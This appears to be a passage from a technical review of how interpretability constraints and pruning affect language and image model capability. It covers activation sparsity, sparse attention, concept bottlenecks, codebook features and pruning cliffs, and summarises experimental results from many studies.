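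At K = 64, perplexity rises from 14.67 to 16.13 on text like the training data, but from 20.96 to 71.23 on Wikipedia articles. A constraint may therefore remove much more capability on unfamiliar text than the usual validation loss suggests. At K = 512, perplexity on Wikipedia is only 24.19, so this decline in performance, unlike the one on ARC-Easy, depends on how tight the constraint is.

### A constraint that applies only during training

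In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) used sparsity to aid training, then ran the finished models with every unit switched on. The models have about 3.6 million parameters and were trained on TinyStories. During training, each model makes every prediction twice, once normally and once with all but k units switched off, and is optimized to reduce the sum of the two losses.

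Perplexity was 5.73 for an ordinary model and between 6.47 and 6.97 for the self-ablating ones, an increase of 13% to 22%. As k fell from 8 to 1, perplexity rose slightly, from 6.47 to 6.58, when each layer determined its own active units, but improved from 6.97 to 6.49 when the selection depended on a first pass through the whole network.

Because the limit is off when the model is in use, these figures measure how much the extra training goal interferes with the main one. They don't test whether developers can tighten the constraint with almost no loss of performance. If a cliff exists, it would appear in the model's loss when only one unit per layer is active, which these figures don't measure.

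### How width and annealing soften the cost

Both sweeps over activation sparsity show that extra width can make up for a tight constraint. With K = 64 and eight layers, Takahashi and colleagues' model had a perplexity of 16.13 at a hidden width of 1,024 and 12.32 at 2,048. The wider model therefore did better than the dense model of width 1,024, which had a perplexity of 14.67. But a dense model of width 2,048 reached 11.22, so the constraint still raised perplexity by about 10%, as it had at the smaller width.

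The benefit of extra width also runs out. Perplexity fell to 10.16 at a width of 4,096, then rose slightly to 10.28 at 8,192. When K is small, a growing share of the neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' widest models are dead, meaning they almost never activate. If a lab compensated for each tightening of the sparsity constraint by adding width, the extra neurons could at some point do nothing, and capability would then fall faster.

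Annealing, or gradually tightening the sparsity limit, helps training reach a good sparse model but doesn't change how good the best possible one is. A model that starts dense can learn its features before the limit tightens, and the hysteresis in deep linear networks suggests that it may then keep them. Takahashi and colleagues tighten their limit over the first 20% of training and report that this greatly improves convergence.

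The tightening may not need to be slow. Gao and colleagues got similar final losses from schedules that removed most of the weights within the first few steps. They also found that a bug had made some parts of the model, including the matrices that read and write tokens, go from dense to sparse quite suddenly midway through training. Fixing it made the models very slightly worse, so they left it in. At least in these models, sudden tightening did no lasting harm as long as training continued afterwards.

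Leaving some parts of a model dense can also reduce the loss in capability. Gao and colleagues give their models a dense table that predicts each token from the one before it. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than four times the number of nonzero weights in their sparsest models. People can read it easily, since each entry is a single fact about a pair of tokens. The table also limits how much capability the model can lose, because a model whose other weights were all zero could still use it to make simple predictions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a design by Drori that combines a sparse core with a dense output layer, and reports that it recovers more of the frontier than making everything sparse.

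Combining weight sparsity with activation sparsity is less reliable. Gao and colleagues limited the weights and also let only about a quarter of the activations be nonzero. A little activation sparsity improved the tradeoff between capability and interpretability, but too much produced models that were both less capable and harder to interpret than others.

### Larger models in 2026

Gao and colleagues reported difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. The larger experiments that year mostly used looser constraints.

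*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies how circuits differ between transformers trained to choose steps in computer-checked proofs. The models have about 416 million weights and are either dense or 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% sparse, with three seeds each for some comparisons. At 90%, about 42 million weights remain, nearly three times as many as in Gao and colleagues' densest setting. Gao and colleagues' models of similar size are all at least 97% sparse.

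In the largest models, activations were made sparse for speed. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) trained versions of Llama 3 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using patterns such as two zeros in every four activations. This slightly worsened loss and accuracy, but mixing in dense training steps recovered them. The best mix had one dense step per sparse step for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger. This could mean larger models tolerate the constraint less well, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Two zeros in four is also a very mild constraint compared with eight active neurons out of thousands.

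### Where a cliff could still be

All four of the main sweeps change the constraint by a factor of two at each step, so they could miss a jump in average loss between two neighbouring settings. If loss only ever rises as the constraint tightens, that jump can't be larger than the difference in average loss between those settings. In Takahashi and colleagues' sweep, the largest such difference is 0.079, between K = 16 and K = 8.

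Training might still fail only at certain settings or for some seeds, in which case the loss would not rise steadily. Korznikov and colleagues' seven models at K = 8 show no sign of a collapse, but seven runs are too few to rule out an occasional one. Individual skills might also disappear suddenly, as the ARC-Easy scores suggest, without changing the average much.

A cliff in the loss itself is most likely to lie beyond the tightest setting anyone tried. At K = 0, Takahashi and colleagues' model would send the same empty hidden state to its last layers whatever the text, so it could predict only from how common each token is. Perplexity would then probably be in the hundreds or higher, compared with 18.75 at K = 8. Most of the capability the model has to lose would therefore disappear between K = 8 and K = 0. The fall would be gentler in Korznikov and colleagues' models, because their attention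 layers would keep working even with every feed-forward neuron off.

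## What happens when attention is narrowed or information must pass through named concepts?

Researchers have removed more than 99% of the attention connections in a 7-billion-parameter language model with only a small rise in prediction loss, but they tried just one setting per model. The clearest break occurs with concept bottlenecks, where some image classifiers are either accurate or interpretable, with nothing in between. Models with discrete codebooks lose capability faster and faster as the number of active codes falls, though the longest sweep has only four settings. Several of the sharpest drops were training failures, since other models did well under the same constraint.

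### Cutting attention to a few connections

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token collect information from the tokens before it. Each attention head divides a token's attention into shares that add up to 1. The more even these shares are, the higher their entropy, as with the concept shares in an entropy penalty.

In ordinary attention no share is exactly zero, so every token has at least a faint connection to every earlier one. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took finished language models and trained them further to close most of these connections. They gave each pair of tokens a random gate, like the ones Louizos and colleagues attached to weights, except that the model computes the probability of its being open from the tokens themselves. Training looks for weights that

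minimize the expected number of open gates, subject to L ≤ τ

where τ is a target slightly above the original model's prediction loss. This turns a complexity budget around, fixing the capability and letting the complexity fall as far as it can.

A multiplier adjusts automatically to meet the target, as in Gallego-Posada and colleagues' method, but here it applies to the prediction loss. It grows when the loss is above τ and shrinks when the loss is below τ. In one run, the loss spiked after about 100,000 steps, and the pressure to close gates eased until the model recovered. Draye and colleagues also trained the model to match the original model's predictions, which made training more stable.

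| Model | Parameters | Length of text | Original loss | Target loss | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 512 tokens | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, so perplexity rose by roughly 2% in GPT-2 and 4% in OLMo. Draye and colleagues describe this as keeping the original loss, which slightly overstates the result. The sparse OLMo also scored close to the original on a range of benchmarks. In a preliminary test on longer texts, they trained a sparse and a dense version of Llama 3.2 1B with a context length of 8,192 tokens. On two tests of finding a fact in a long text, the sparse version scored 91.9% and 92.2%, and the dense version scored 91.8% and 92.5%.

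The percentages in the table make the two models look more alike than they are. A text of 64 tokens has 2,080 pairs in which a token can attend to itself or an earlier one, so 0.22% leaves each GPT-2 head about five connections for the whole text. The same calculation gives OLMo about 580 connections per head, or roughly one per token, 16 times GPT-2's rate. If a lab set a limit as a percentage, the constraint would therefore change with the length of the text.

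Many of the lost connections probably carried little information. In ordinary attention, a head's shares must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is useful. Much of the attention in GPT-2's later layers goes to the marker at the start of the text. In the sparse model, attention to this marker falls to almost nothing in the later layers, because a head can close its gates.

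But training the sparse model does more than remove the original's weak connections. Only 5–10% of the sparse model's connections are among the strongest in the corresponding head of the original, compared with 2–5% for heads matched at random. This may be why gradual training matters. Draye and colleagues say that putting a hard limit on the number of connections in a finished model breaks it immediately. Their method took a week for GPT-2 and two weeks for OLMo, on a single chip. The resulting circuits were much smaller. Nine heads explained 90% of the sparse GPT-2's behaviour when copying a letter, compared with 61 in the original.

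These results don't give a curve of capability against number of connections, because each model was trained with only one loss target, τ. They show that a good model exists at 0.44% of connections, but not whether capability would collapse at 0.3%. Training OLMo again with targets of, say, 2.27, 2.33 and 2.40 would start to fill this in. Since τ fixes the loss, a cliff would appear in such a sweep as a number of connections that stayed the same while the target loosened, then dropped once τ was high enough to allow the models beyond the cliff.

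The method also needs a trained model to start from, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives as its main limitation. Draye and colleagues leave open whether models trained with sparse attention from the start would develop different or simpler circuits.

### When concentrated attention breaks training

Developers can also narrow attention by penalizing its entropy, but this risks destabilizing training. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) found that when attention entropy falls close to zero, the training loss often starts to oscillate or grows without limit. They call this drop in entropy "entropy collapse."

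To check that low entropy was a cause of unstable training and not just a symptom, Zhai and colleagues trained an image transformer and multiplied its attention scores by ten partway through. Attention converts scores into shares using exponentials, so this concentrates attention sharply on the highest-scoring token. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, with an entropy of 0.83. Scores of 20, 10 and 0 give the first token more than 99.99%, with an entropy of about 0.0005. When the scores were multiplied at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy dropped to nearly zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50 the drop was smaller and the model recovered, but it ended up less accurate than a model trained without the change.

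The difference seems to come from the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves too sharply, a training step of normal size overshoots the minimum and increases the loss. Only the early change made the curvature sharp enough for this to happen. Zhai and colleagues also proved that the lowest possible entropy falls exponentially as the weights behind the attention scores grow, so steady growth in those weights can make entropy collapse quite suddenly.

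The remedy was to write each weight matrix as a matrix of fixed size multiplied by a learned number. The network can still represent exactly the same functions, but training moves through them differently. Seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up diverged with the usual method, while all eight converged with the new one, at an average accuracy of 81.4%. The divergence was therefore a training failure, not a limit on what the network could do.

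Fixing the learned number at 1 does restrict the network, and accuracy was then 69.8%, compared with 82.2% when the number was free to vary. Zhai and colleagues attribute this loss to reduced capacity. Ruling out a limit is generally much easier than establishing one, because a single good model under the same constraint shows that a collapse was a training failure, while proving a true limit requires an argument covering every possible setting of the weights.

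Low attention entropy isn't harmful in itself. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that attention becomes more concentrated on its own when models train on longer texts. But forcing entropy down may not help. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), a model first trained on simple abstract data developed three useful heads with an average entropy of 0.8. A penalty that pushed three heads in another model to the same entropy left that model substantially less accurate on the test task, averaged over ten seeds. The low entropy seems to have been a by-product of what the first model had learned.

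One way to guard against collapse is to penalize distance from a target entropy, as *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026) does, so that overly concentrated attention is also penalized. *Differentiable Entropy Regularization* (2025) reports 80.1% accuracy for an image transformer at 75% sparsity but treats its language-model results as exploratory. There seems to be no published experiment that raises an attention-entropy penalty step by step in a language model, so nobody knows how capability changes as the penalty increases.

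### A missing concept is a real limit

If the named concepts leave out something the answer depends on, a concept bottleneck can limit performance in a way that no training method will fix. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests this using artificial pictures of robots and a list of concepts that omits foot shape. Several designs let extra information from the image reach the output, so they could in principle recover the missing shape. But none beat an ordinary network, even with perfect corrections to the listed concepts. One design encoded foot shape but made little use of it.

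This extra route is usually called a side channel. If it is unrestricted, the model can reach full accuracy but may not use the concepts, so correcting a concept may not change the answer. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) let the side channel vary together with the concepts, so correcting a concept also adjusts the side channel. This improved accuracy on several tasks with incomplete concepts while keeping the corrections effective.

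The most informative sweep restricts the side channel. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, replaced the side channel with a fixed value that doesn't depend on the image, then measured how often the prediction stayed the same. A model that scores 100% relies only on its concepts. Debot and Marra penalized disagreement between the predictions made with the original side channel and with the fixed value, using 13 penalty strengths from 0 to 5 in networks of three sizes.

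On photographs of celebrities, where the concepts are incomplete, models that relied less on the side channel were less accurate, and a developer could choose a balance between the two. The penalty reduced the accuracy of the most accurate linear model only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%, while the model's largest weights moved from unnamed side-channel neurons to concepts such as grey hair.

The other task was to add two handwritten digits. The concepts were the digits themselves, so they contained all the information needed to compute the sum. Models with a neural network between the concepts and the answer were highly accurate with almost no use of the side channel. Models with a linear output layer were either very accurate and wholly dependent on the side channel, or very inaccurate and independent of it.

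The linear models fail because a linear layer can't add digits in this form. To recognize a total of 9, it has to give positive scores to 0 + 9 and 1 + 8 and negative scores to 0 + 8 and 1 + 9. Each score is a constant plus one weight for the first digit and one for the second. The two positive cases use the same four weights as the two negative ones, so both pairs of scores must have the same sum, which can't be both positive and negative. This limits the models' capability however long they are trained.

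The gap between the two extremes may still come partly from the penalty. A model could use its side channel for half the images and the fixed value for the rest, and would then fall about halfway between the extremes on both accuracy and independence. Models that mix the two in different proportions lie on a straight line, and a penalty tends to skip straight stretches of a frontier. A limit on how often the model may use the side channel might produce these intermediate models. Debot and Marra plot only the runs with the best combinations of accuracy and independence, so their plots can't show whether the penalty contributes to the gap.

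One design in the same experiment did no better than the linear models. It seemed to have hit the same limit, but the cause turned out to be a training problem. The design applies logical rules to the concepts, and with enough rules it should be able to add digits. When Debot and Marra supplied it with rules from a decision tree, it became almost perfectly accurate and almost perfectly independent of the side channel.

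### How many concepts does a model need?

Another way to tighten a concept bottleneck is to allow fewer concepts. *VLG-CBM* (2024) reports accuracy when about five concepts affect each decision, which is few enough for a person to check. It also reports the average accuracy over several such limits.

| Method | Dataset | Five concepts | Average over limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM (earlier method) | First | 53.5% | 69.1% |
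| VLG-CBM | First | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| LF-CBM (earlier method) | Second | 60.3% | 67.9% |
| VLG-CBM | Second | 73.2% | 74.0% |

With the earlier method, accuracy on the first dataset is 16 points lower at five concepts than its average across concept limits. VLG-CBM, which trains its concepts with help from a model that links images to text, loses almost no accuracy. Five concepts were therefore enough for the task, and the earlier method's accuracy dropped because of the quality of its concepts. An average can't show at which limit accuracy begins to fall or whether it falls abruptly.

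*Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) looked inside BERT, an early language model, for 3, 5, 10, 50 or 100 concepts that would be enough to recover its predictions when sorting news articles into four categories. Ten concepts recovered the predictions better than five, but with 50 or 100, where the constraint was loosest, the method failed to learn at all. This was almost certainly a training failure, because a system with 100 concepts could ignore 90 of them and do as well as one with ten. Otherwise, the curve of recovery against number of concepts has an elbow near four, the number of categories, but five settings are too few to show whether the change is abrupt or just steep.

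Modern language models have had less testing of this kind. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), neurons representing concepts such as "sport" or "business" identified the right concept in 94% to 99% of texts on four datasets. All four results were within 0.6 percentage points of those from a version of Llama 3 8B trained directly for the task. This is encouraging, but sorting texts into a few categories needs far less information than writing them.

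Madsen and colleagues use a more flexible design that splits each hidden state into three parts: one from named concepts, one from a much larger set of unnamed concepts, and a residual containing whatever is left. Developers can set how many concepts of each kind are active at once and how often training drops the residual. A sweep over these settings would show whether a language model's performance declines smoothly as it loses the residual or fails abruptly, like that of the linear digit-adders. Debot and Marra leave language for future work, and there seems to be no sweep comparable to theirs for language models yet.

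### Replacing activations with a few codes

A codebook limits the information a model can pass on, but its entries aren't named in advance. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) gave parts of a transformer a learned list of vectors, usually 10,000, called codes. The model compares each activation there with every code and replaces it with the sum of the k most similar codes. People can then study which texts trigger each code.

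This is a very tight bottleneck. One code out of 10,000 carries at most 14 bits, eight codes carry at most 91 bits, and 100 codes carry at most 804 bits. An ordinary activation of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can carry 16,384 bits.

The longest sweep uses an artificial task in which the model continues a sequence of two-digit states. Each of the 100 states can lead to ten others with equal probability. These are the results with codebooks in both the attention and the feed-forward layers.

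| Active codes (k) | Codes in the list | Loss | Valid moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codebook | – | 1.179 | 96.8% |
| 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 95.8% |
| 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 91.5% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 76.3% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 63.7% |

Each halving of k raises the loss by about 0.002 between k = 128 and 16, 0.01 between 16 and 4, and 0.03 between 4 and 1. Takahashi and colleagues found the same accelerating decline in performance when they limited active units. The loss shows no visible break, but the sweep could easily miss one because it changes k by factors of four and eight and also changes the length of the list.

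The share of valid moves falls much further, by 15 points between k = 16 and k = 4, while the loss rises by only 0.021. Even a perfect model can't predict which of the ten possible states comes next, so its loss would be about 1.15 per digit. The ordinary model's loss is only 0.03 above that minimum, so a rise of 0.021 is large compared with the avoidable loss that remains. A lab that looked only at the size of the loss would conclude that the constraint did almost no harm.

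Only two settings of k allow a direct comparison on real text. Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to the attention heads of a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters and trained it on Wikipedia articles. Its loss was 2.41 without codebooks, 2.55 at k = 64 and 2.74 at k = 8. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.72, so setting k to 8 raised the loss about as much as shrinking the model to less than half its size. Two settings are too few to tell whether the loss rises smoothly between them.

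Where the codebooks go can matter more than how many codes are active. On the artificial task, a model with codebooks only in its attention heads, and one active code per codebook, made valid moves 96.4% of the time. In the Wikipedia model, codebooks on the feed-forward layers gave a loss of 3.03 even with 100 active codes (k = 100). Splitting each activation into 16 pieces, each with its own codebook and k = 64, reduced the loss to 2.57. If each codebook has the usual 10,000 codes, the split version can carry nearly 9,000 bits instead of 804, so much of the improvement probably came from loosening the constraint. Some came from training, since a learning rate ten times higher for the codebooks raised accuracy by 4–5%.

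The length of the list seems less important for the finished model. In the one-code model, most of the 10,000 codes in each list were never active by the end of training, yet starting with fewer codes made the model less accurate. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) tests lists of 50 to 1,200 codes used to explain an existing model. Short lists forced several concepts to share a code, and long ones left many codes unused, but these results concern the explanations, not the model's own loss.

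Whether the model was already trained made the largest difference. When Tamkin and colleagues added attention codebooks to a model with random weights instead of a trained one, the share of valid moves on the artificial task fell from 96.4% to 52.4%. On Wikipedia, next-token accuracy fell from 46.2% to 38.5%. The models that started from random weights had less training overall, which could explain part of the gap, but they were under the same constraint. A lab that tried codebooks only on new models could mistake this drop for an effect of the interpretability constraint.

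## Why do pruned models so often fall off a cliff?

Pruning removes weights, neurons or layers from a model after ordinary, unconstrained training. As more parts are removed, capability usually holds steady at first and then falls steeply. Most of the steep fall comes from damage that further training can repair. In one experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, removing 90% of the weights at once made its predictions almost useless, but a short period of further training reversed more than three-quarters of the rise in prediction loss. A lab that adds a constraint to an existing model should therefore expect a cliff mainly if it doesn't train the model further after pruning.

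### A long flat stretch, then a steep fall

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. The share of weights at zero is the model's sparsity.

Performance stays flat at first because small weights contribute little. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the smallest 20% account for 0.4% of the sum of their squares, the smallest half for 7%, the smallest 70% for 22% and the smallest 90% for 56%. When the inputs are independent and of similar size, removing weights causes an average squared error in the layer's output that is proportional to their share of that sum. The damage therefore starts slowly and accelerates. Each later layer also adds its own errors to the ones it receives. Together, these effects can produce a steep fall even if the model has no threshold at which it fails.

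Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of the pattern in *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*. They pruned pretrained transformers in one step, then trained the remaining weights on a particular task. They could usually remove 30–50% of the weights without a significant drop in performance. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, performance began to fall steeply at about 60% sparsity for BERT-base and 40% for OPT-1.3B, although OPT-1.3B has about ten times as many parameters.

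Jaiswal and colleagues define the turning point as the sparsity at which removing slightly more weights takes performance more than 1% below the original. This threshold marks the end of the flat part of the curve, but even a gradual decline would eventually fall below it, so the definition doesn't show that the drop is abrupt. Their plots do show the decline steepening, more so in image models than in language models.

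They concluded that the turning point depends on the task and not on the model's size, but BERT and OPT differ in many ways besides size. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) compared three sizes of Llama 2 pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda, which ranks each weight by its magnitude multiplied by the typical size of its input. Average accuracy over five tasks fell by 16 points in the 7-billion-parameter model, 12 points in the 13-billion model and 6 points in the 70-billion model. Within a family, larger models seem to tolerate pruning better.

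Performance drops sharply at lower levels of pruning when whole neurons are removed. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) removed between 5% and 35% of the neurons from Qwen models specialized in mathematics or code. Performance declined more steeply once more than 15–20% of the neurons were gone, and in the same range the models increasingly failed to stop generating text. The mathematics scores count only exact matches, which may explain some of the steepness.

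### How a sharp fall can be continuous

In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) measured the fall in much finer steps. They trained two small image classifiers, one fully connected and one convolutional, on handwritten digits and on handwritten Japanese characters. They removed the weakest connections in 5,000 equal steps, retraining the network being pruned after each step. They tracked accuracy, how evenly the predictions were spread over the ten classes, and how confident each prediction was.

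The fully connected network kept working on digits until less than 1% of its connections remained. On the harder Japanese characters, accuracy declined earlier and more gradually, then collapsed at about 1.2%. Near the collapse, Pesce and colleagues describe accuracy A by a power law:

A ∝ (p − p_c)^μ

Here p is the share of connections left, p_c is the critical share and μ is an exponent estimated from the measurements. The formula makes most sense for accuracy above chance, because a classifier that always gives the same answer still scores 10%. It describes a second-order transition, in which accuracy above chance falls continuously to zero.

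Such a curve can still be extremely steep. Suppose μ is 0.1. When the distance from p_c shrinks to a hundredth of its starting value, accuracy above chance is still 63% of what it was. At a millionth of the starting distance it is still 25%, and all of that is lost between there and p_c. A developer who pruned in steps of normal size would see a cliff, even though the curve is continuous.

The experiment can't fully rule out a jump. Each step removed 0.02% of the original connections, so the last 1% went in only 50 steps, each removing at least 2% of the connections that remained. Pesce and colleagues also could not reliably estimate the exponents for the fully connected network on Japanese characters, because the results fluctuated too much.

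Plotting capability against sparsity makes late losses look more sudden than they are. Going from 0% to 50% sparsity halves the number of weights, and so does going from 98.4% to 99.2%. If every halving lowered accuracy by two points, the average slope would be more than 60 times as steep over the second range as over the first, but a plot against the logarithm of the number of remaining weights would be a straight line. This choice of axis may explain part of the cliff in models that fail only beyond 98% sparsity, but it explains much less in models that fail at 60%.

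### A few layers fail first

Liu, Praveen and Sheng (August 2026) looked for cliffs in several image models in *Breaking the Compression Barrier*. Their gradual method removed 30% of the remaining weights in each of 15 rounds, with up to 40 passes through the training data after each round. They removed only 10% per round from the vision transformer, which failed earlier. They also pruned some models in a single step and then trained them for up to 400 passes.

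Liu and colleagues found that VGG16, a convolutional network, reached its cliff at about 98% sparsity when they removed individual weights and at about 90% when they removed whole channels. The vision transformer reached its cliff at about 60% when they removed whole parts. They found cliffs with both single-step and gradual pruning, and suggest that the limit comes from the model rather than the pruning method.

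Their detailed results for VGG16 look less like a cliff. With a method that adapts the sparsity of each layer, accuracy was 91.3% when 1% of the weights remained and 89.6% when 0.57% remained. Their test for the start of a collapse is also fairly sensitive, and detects a kink in the accuracy curve as readily as a jump. A step counts if accuracy falls by at least half a point more than in the step before, so a fall of 0.3 points followed by one of 0.9 would qualify.

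The damage was concentrated in a few places. Liu and colleagues compared each layer's activations in the pruned network with those in the original. In two badly damaged layers of VGG16, about 56% of the activations had changed sign, compared with 28% in the layer after them. In the vision transformer, the structural changes between 64% and 71% sparsity were mostly in two types of component.

To test whether these places mattered, they restored a small number of connections in the most damaged layers and trained again. At 99.43% sparsity, this raised the accuracy of EfficientNetB0, another image network, from 82.6% to 83.4%. Restoring connections at random, with a fixed allocation to each layer, gave 81.9%. The largest gain in their main experiments was 4.8 points, in a network that had lost whole channels. Choosing which connections to restore helps, but it does not recover most of the lost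 accuracy.

### Removing whole layers

Language models can lose several layers with little effect and then fail when they lose one or two more. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) links this sudden failure to the depth at which a model settles on an answer to a multiple-choice question.

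They passed the hidden state after each layer through the model's output stage, as if that layer were the last, to get a score for every answer at every depth. They then subtracted the highest wrong answer's score from the right answer's score and averaged the difference over many questions. The average stayed negative through the early layers, then rose abruptly above zero at layer 18 in Llama 3 8B, layer 19 in Llama 2 7B and layer 30 in Qwen3-4B.

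Shi and colleagues pruned models by repeatedly removing the layer that changed the hidden state least, and restarted from a better earlier version if performance collapsed too soon. The method first removed layers after the crossing point, and the models mostly kept working. Once it began removing layers before that point, the average did not rise above zero at any depth, and accuracy collapsed. Qwen3-4B has only about 17% of its layers after the crossing point, compared with about 40% in the Llama models, and it failed at a lower pruning rate.

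Across all combinations of model and task, the depth of the crossing point correlated at −0.96 with the pruning rate at which performance collapsed. But this figure rests on only three models, two of which cross at almost the same layer, so it may mostly reflect the difference between Qwen and the two Llamas.

Removing individual layers gives more direct evidence. Llama 3 8B averaged 75.9% over seven benchmarks without layer 19, just after the crossing point, but 68.7% without layer 17, just before it. The average was 59.2% with layers 17 and 18 both removed, and 66.6% with layers 18 and 19 removed. The effect varied greatly by task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, accuracy was 47.4% with only layer 17 removed and 71.9% with only layer 19 removed. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, the model scored about 81% in both cases.

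Further training repaired only some of this damage. Llama 3 8B partly recovered its ability to favour the right answer after losing 12 of its 32 layers (37.5%), but not after losing 13 (40.6%). The retraining consisted of three passes over the data, and a longer run might have moved the limit. But a model with fewer layers has fewer steps in which to compute an answer, and training can't add steps.

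Reading answers from the middle of a model can miss an answer that an early layer contains in a form the output stage can't yet decode. The crossing point may therefore show when the answer becomes decodable rather than when the model computes it. The experiments also cover only multiple-choice questions, where a small change in scores can switch the chosen answer.

### One sparsity level, several ways to reach it

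Developers can prune a model in one step (one-shot pruning) or alternate between removing some weights and retraining the rest (iterative pruning). *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020) removes 20% of the remaining weights in each round, so reaching 90% sparsity takes 11 rounds. Comparing the two methods at the same sparsity helps separate the effect of having fewer weights from the effect of losing them suddenly.

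*The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison on language models. Most one-shot methods prune one layer at a time and try to keep each layer's output close to the original. The paper's method, ELSA, instead trains the whole model to predict text while pulling its weights towards a sparse copy. It repeatedly updates that copy, keeping only the weights that matter most. At high sparsity the pull grows gradually, so the model can adapt before the other weights are removed.

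The table shows how these methods performed on Llama 2 7B with ordinary web text, with results converted from perplexity to prediction loss. The unpruned model's loss is 1.98. ALPS performs best of the one-shot methods at high sparsity.

| Sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda | ALPS | ELSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.06 | 2.22 | 2.20 | 2.28 |
| 60% | 7.63 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.43 |
| 70% | 10.24 | 4.40 | 3.01 | 2.64 |
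| 80% | failed | 7.89 | 3.85 | 2.97 |
| 90% | failed | 9.21 | 5.20 | 3.14 |

Under magnitude pruning, the loss rises by 4.6 between 50% and 60% sparsity. At 70% it is close to 10.4, the loss from guessing evenly among the 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. With Wanda, the steep rise comes between 60% and 80%. With ELSA, the loss has no steep rise. It is only 3.35 at 95% sparsity and 3.69 at 99%, which is still lower than Wanda's loss at 70%.

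All four columns describe the same starting model, but the steep part moves or disappears with the pruning method, so the model alone does not determine where a cliff occurs. Lee and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the "sparsity wall" that researchers had reported at 50–60%.

Retraining the Wanda model at 90% sparsity, with as much data as ELSA used, cut its loss from 9.21 to 3.55. Pruning had raised the loss by 7.23, and retraining reversed 78% of that rise, leaving 1.57. ELSA left a slightly smaller rise of 1.16, for about the same computing time. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training during or after pruning, and a smaller part from letting training influence which weights survive. Retraining only a small set of added parameters, a less demanding technique called LoRA, left the loss at 4.18.

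At 50% sparsity, ELSA was slightly worse than the better one-shot methods. Its advantage appears only when the damage is large enough to need repair. It also used 32,768 passages of text, compared with 128 for the one-shot methods. In a separate test on a small model, Lee and colleagues found that training to match the original model's outputs worked better than training to predict text when data were scarce. As they added more data, output matching soon stopped improving, while text prediction continued to improve.

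Experiments on smaller networks broadly agree. *Exploring the Performance of Pruning Methods in Neural Networks* (2023) found that one-shot and iterative pruning performed about equally until half the network was gone, after which performance fell steeply sooner with one-shot pruning. Jaiswal and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods below 50% sparsity in BERT-base. The methods removed nearly the same weights at low sparsity, but their choices diverged as sparsity rose. One reason one-shot pruning can fail suddenly is layer collapse, in which it removes so much of one layer that little or no signal gets through. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) reports that one-shot methods are more prone to this.

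Gradual removal isn't always better. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) found that one-shot pruning beat iterative pruning at rates below 80% when retraining continued until the network stopped improving. Iterative pruning did better at higher rates and in transformers. At moderate sparsity, the amount of retraining may matter more than the number of pruning steps. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that sparse transformers recovered from sudden increases in sparsity if training continued.

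### Training with parts missing

These models all began as fully trained dense models, even if they were later retrained. In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) tested whether training a network under a restriction helps it withstand that restriction. They trained small networks on handwritten digits while switching off a random share of the neurons, then tested each network with a separately chosen share switched off, and averaged the results over 20 training runs.

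Networks trained with 10% of their neurons turned off stopped working properly when about 60% were off in the test. With 70% off in the test, networks trained with fewer than about 25% off failed, while those trained with between 25% and 70% off still worked. Networks trained with more than 70% off never learned well. The same loss of neurons could therefore disable one network but not another, depending only on how they had been trained.

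Pan and colleagues judge failure by whether a larger training set makes the test loss worse, and they find signs of a continuous transition at the boundary between success and failure. Their test differs from pruning because a new random set of neurons is turned off each time the network runs. The network therefore has to work with whichever neurons remain, while a sparse model can learn to use connections that stay in place.

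It also matters which connections remain. Pesce and colleagues randomly rewired their pruned networks while keeping the number of connections at each neuron the same. When trained from the original starting weights, these networks still learned, though less well than the full model. Networks of the same size with entirely random connections couldn't learn at all. A lab that trains a sparse model from scratch therefore needs a way to find good connections, such as starting with a dense network or letting weights return after they reach zero.

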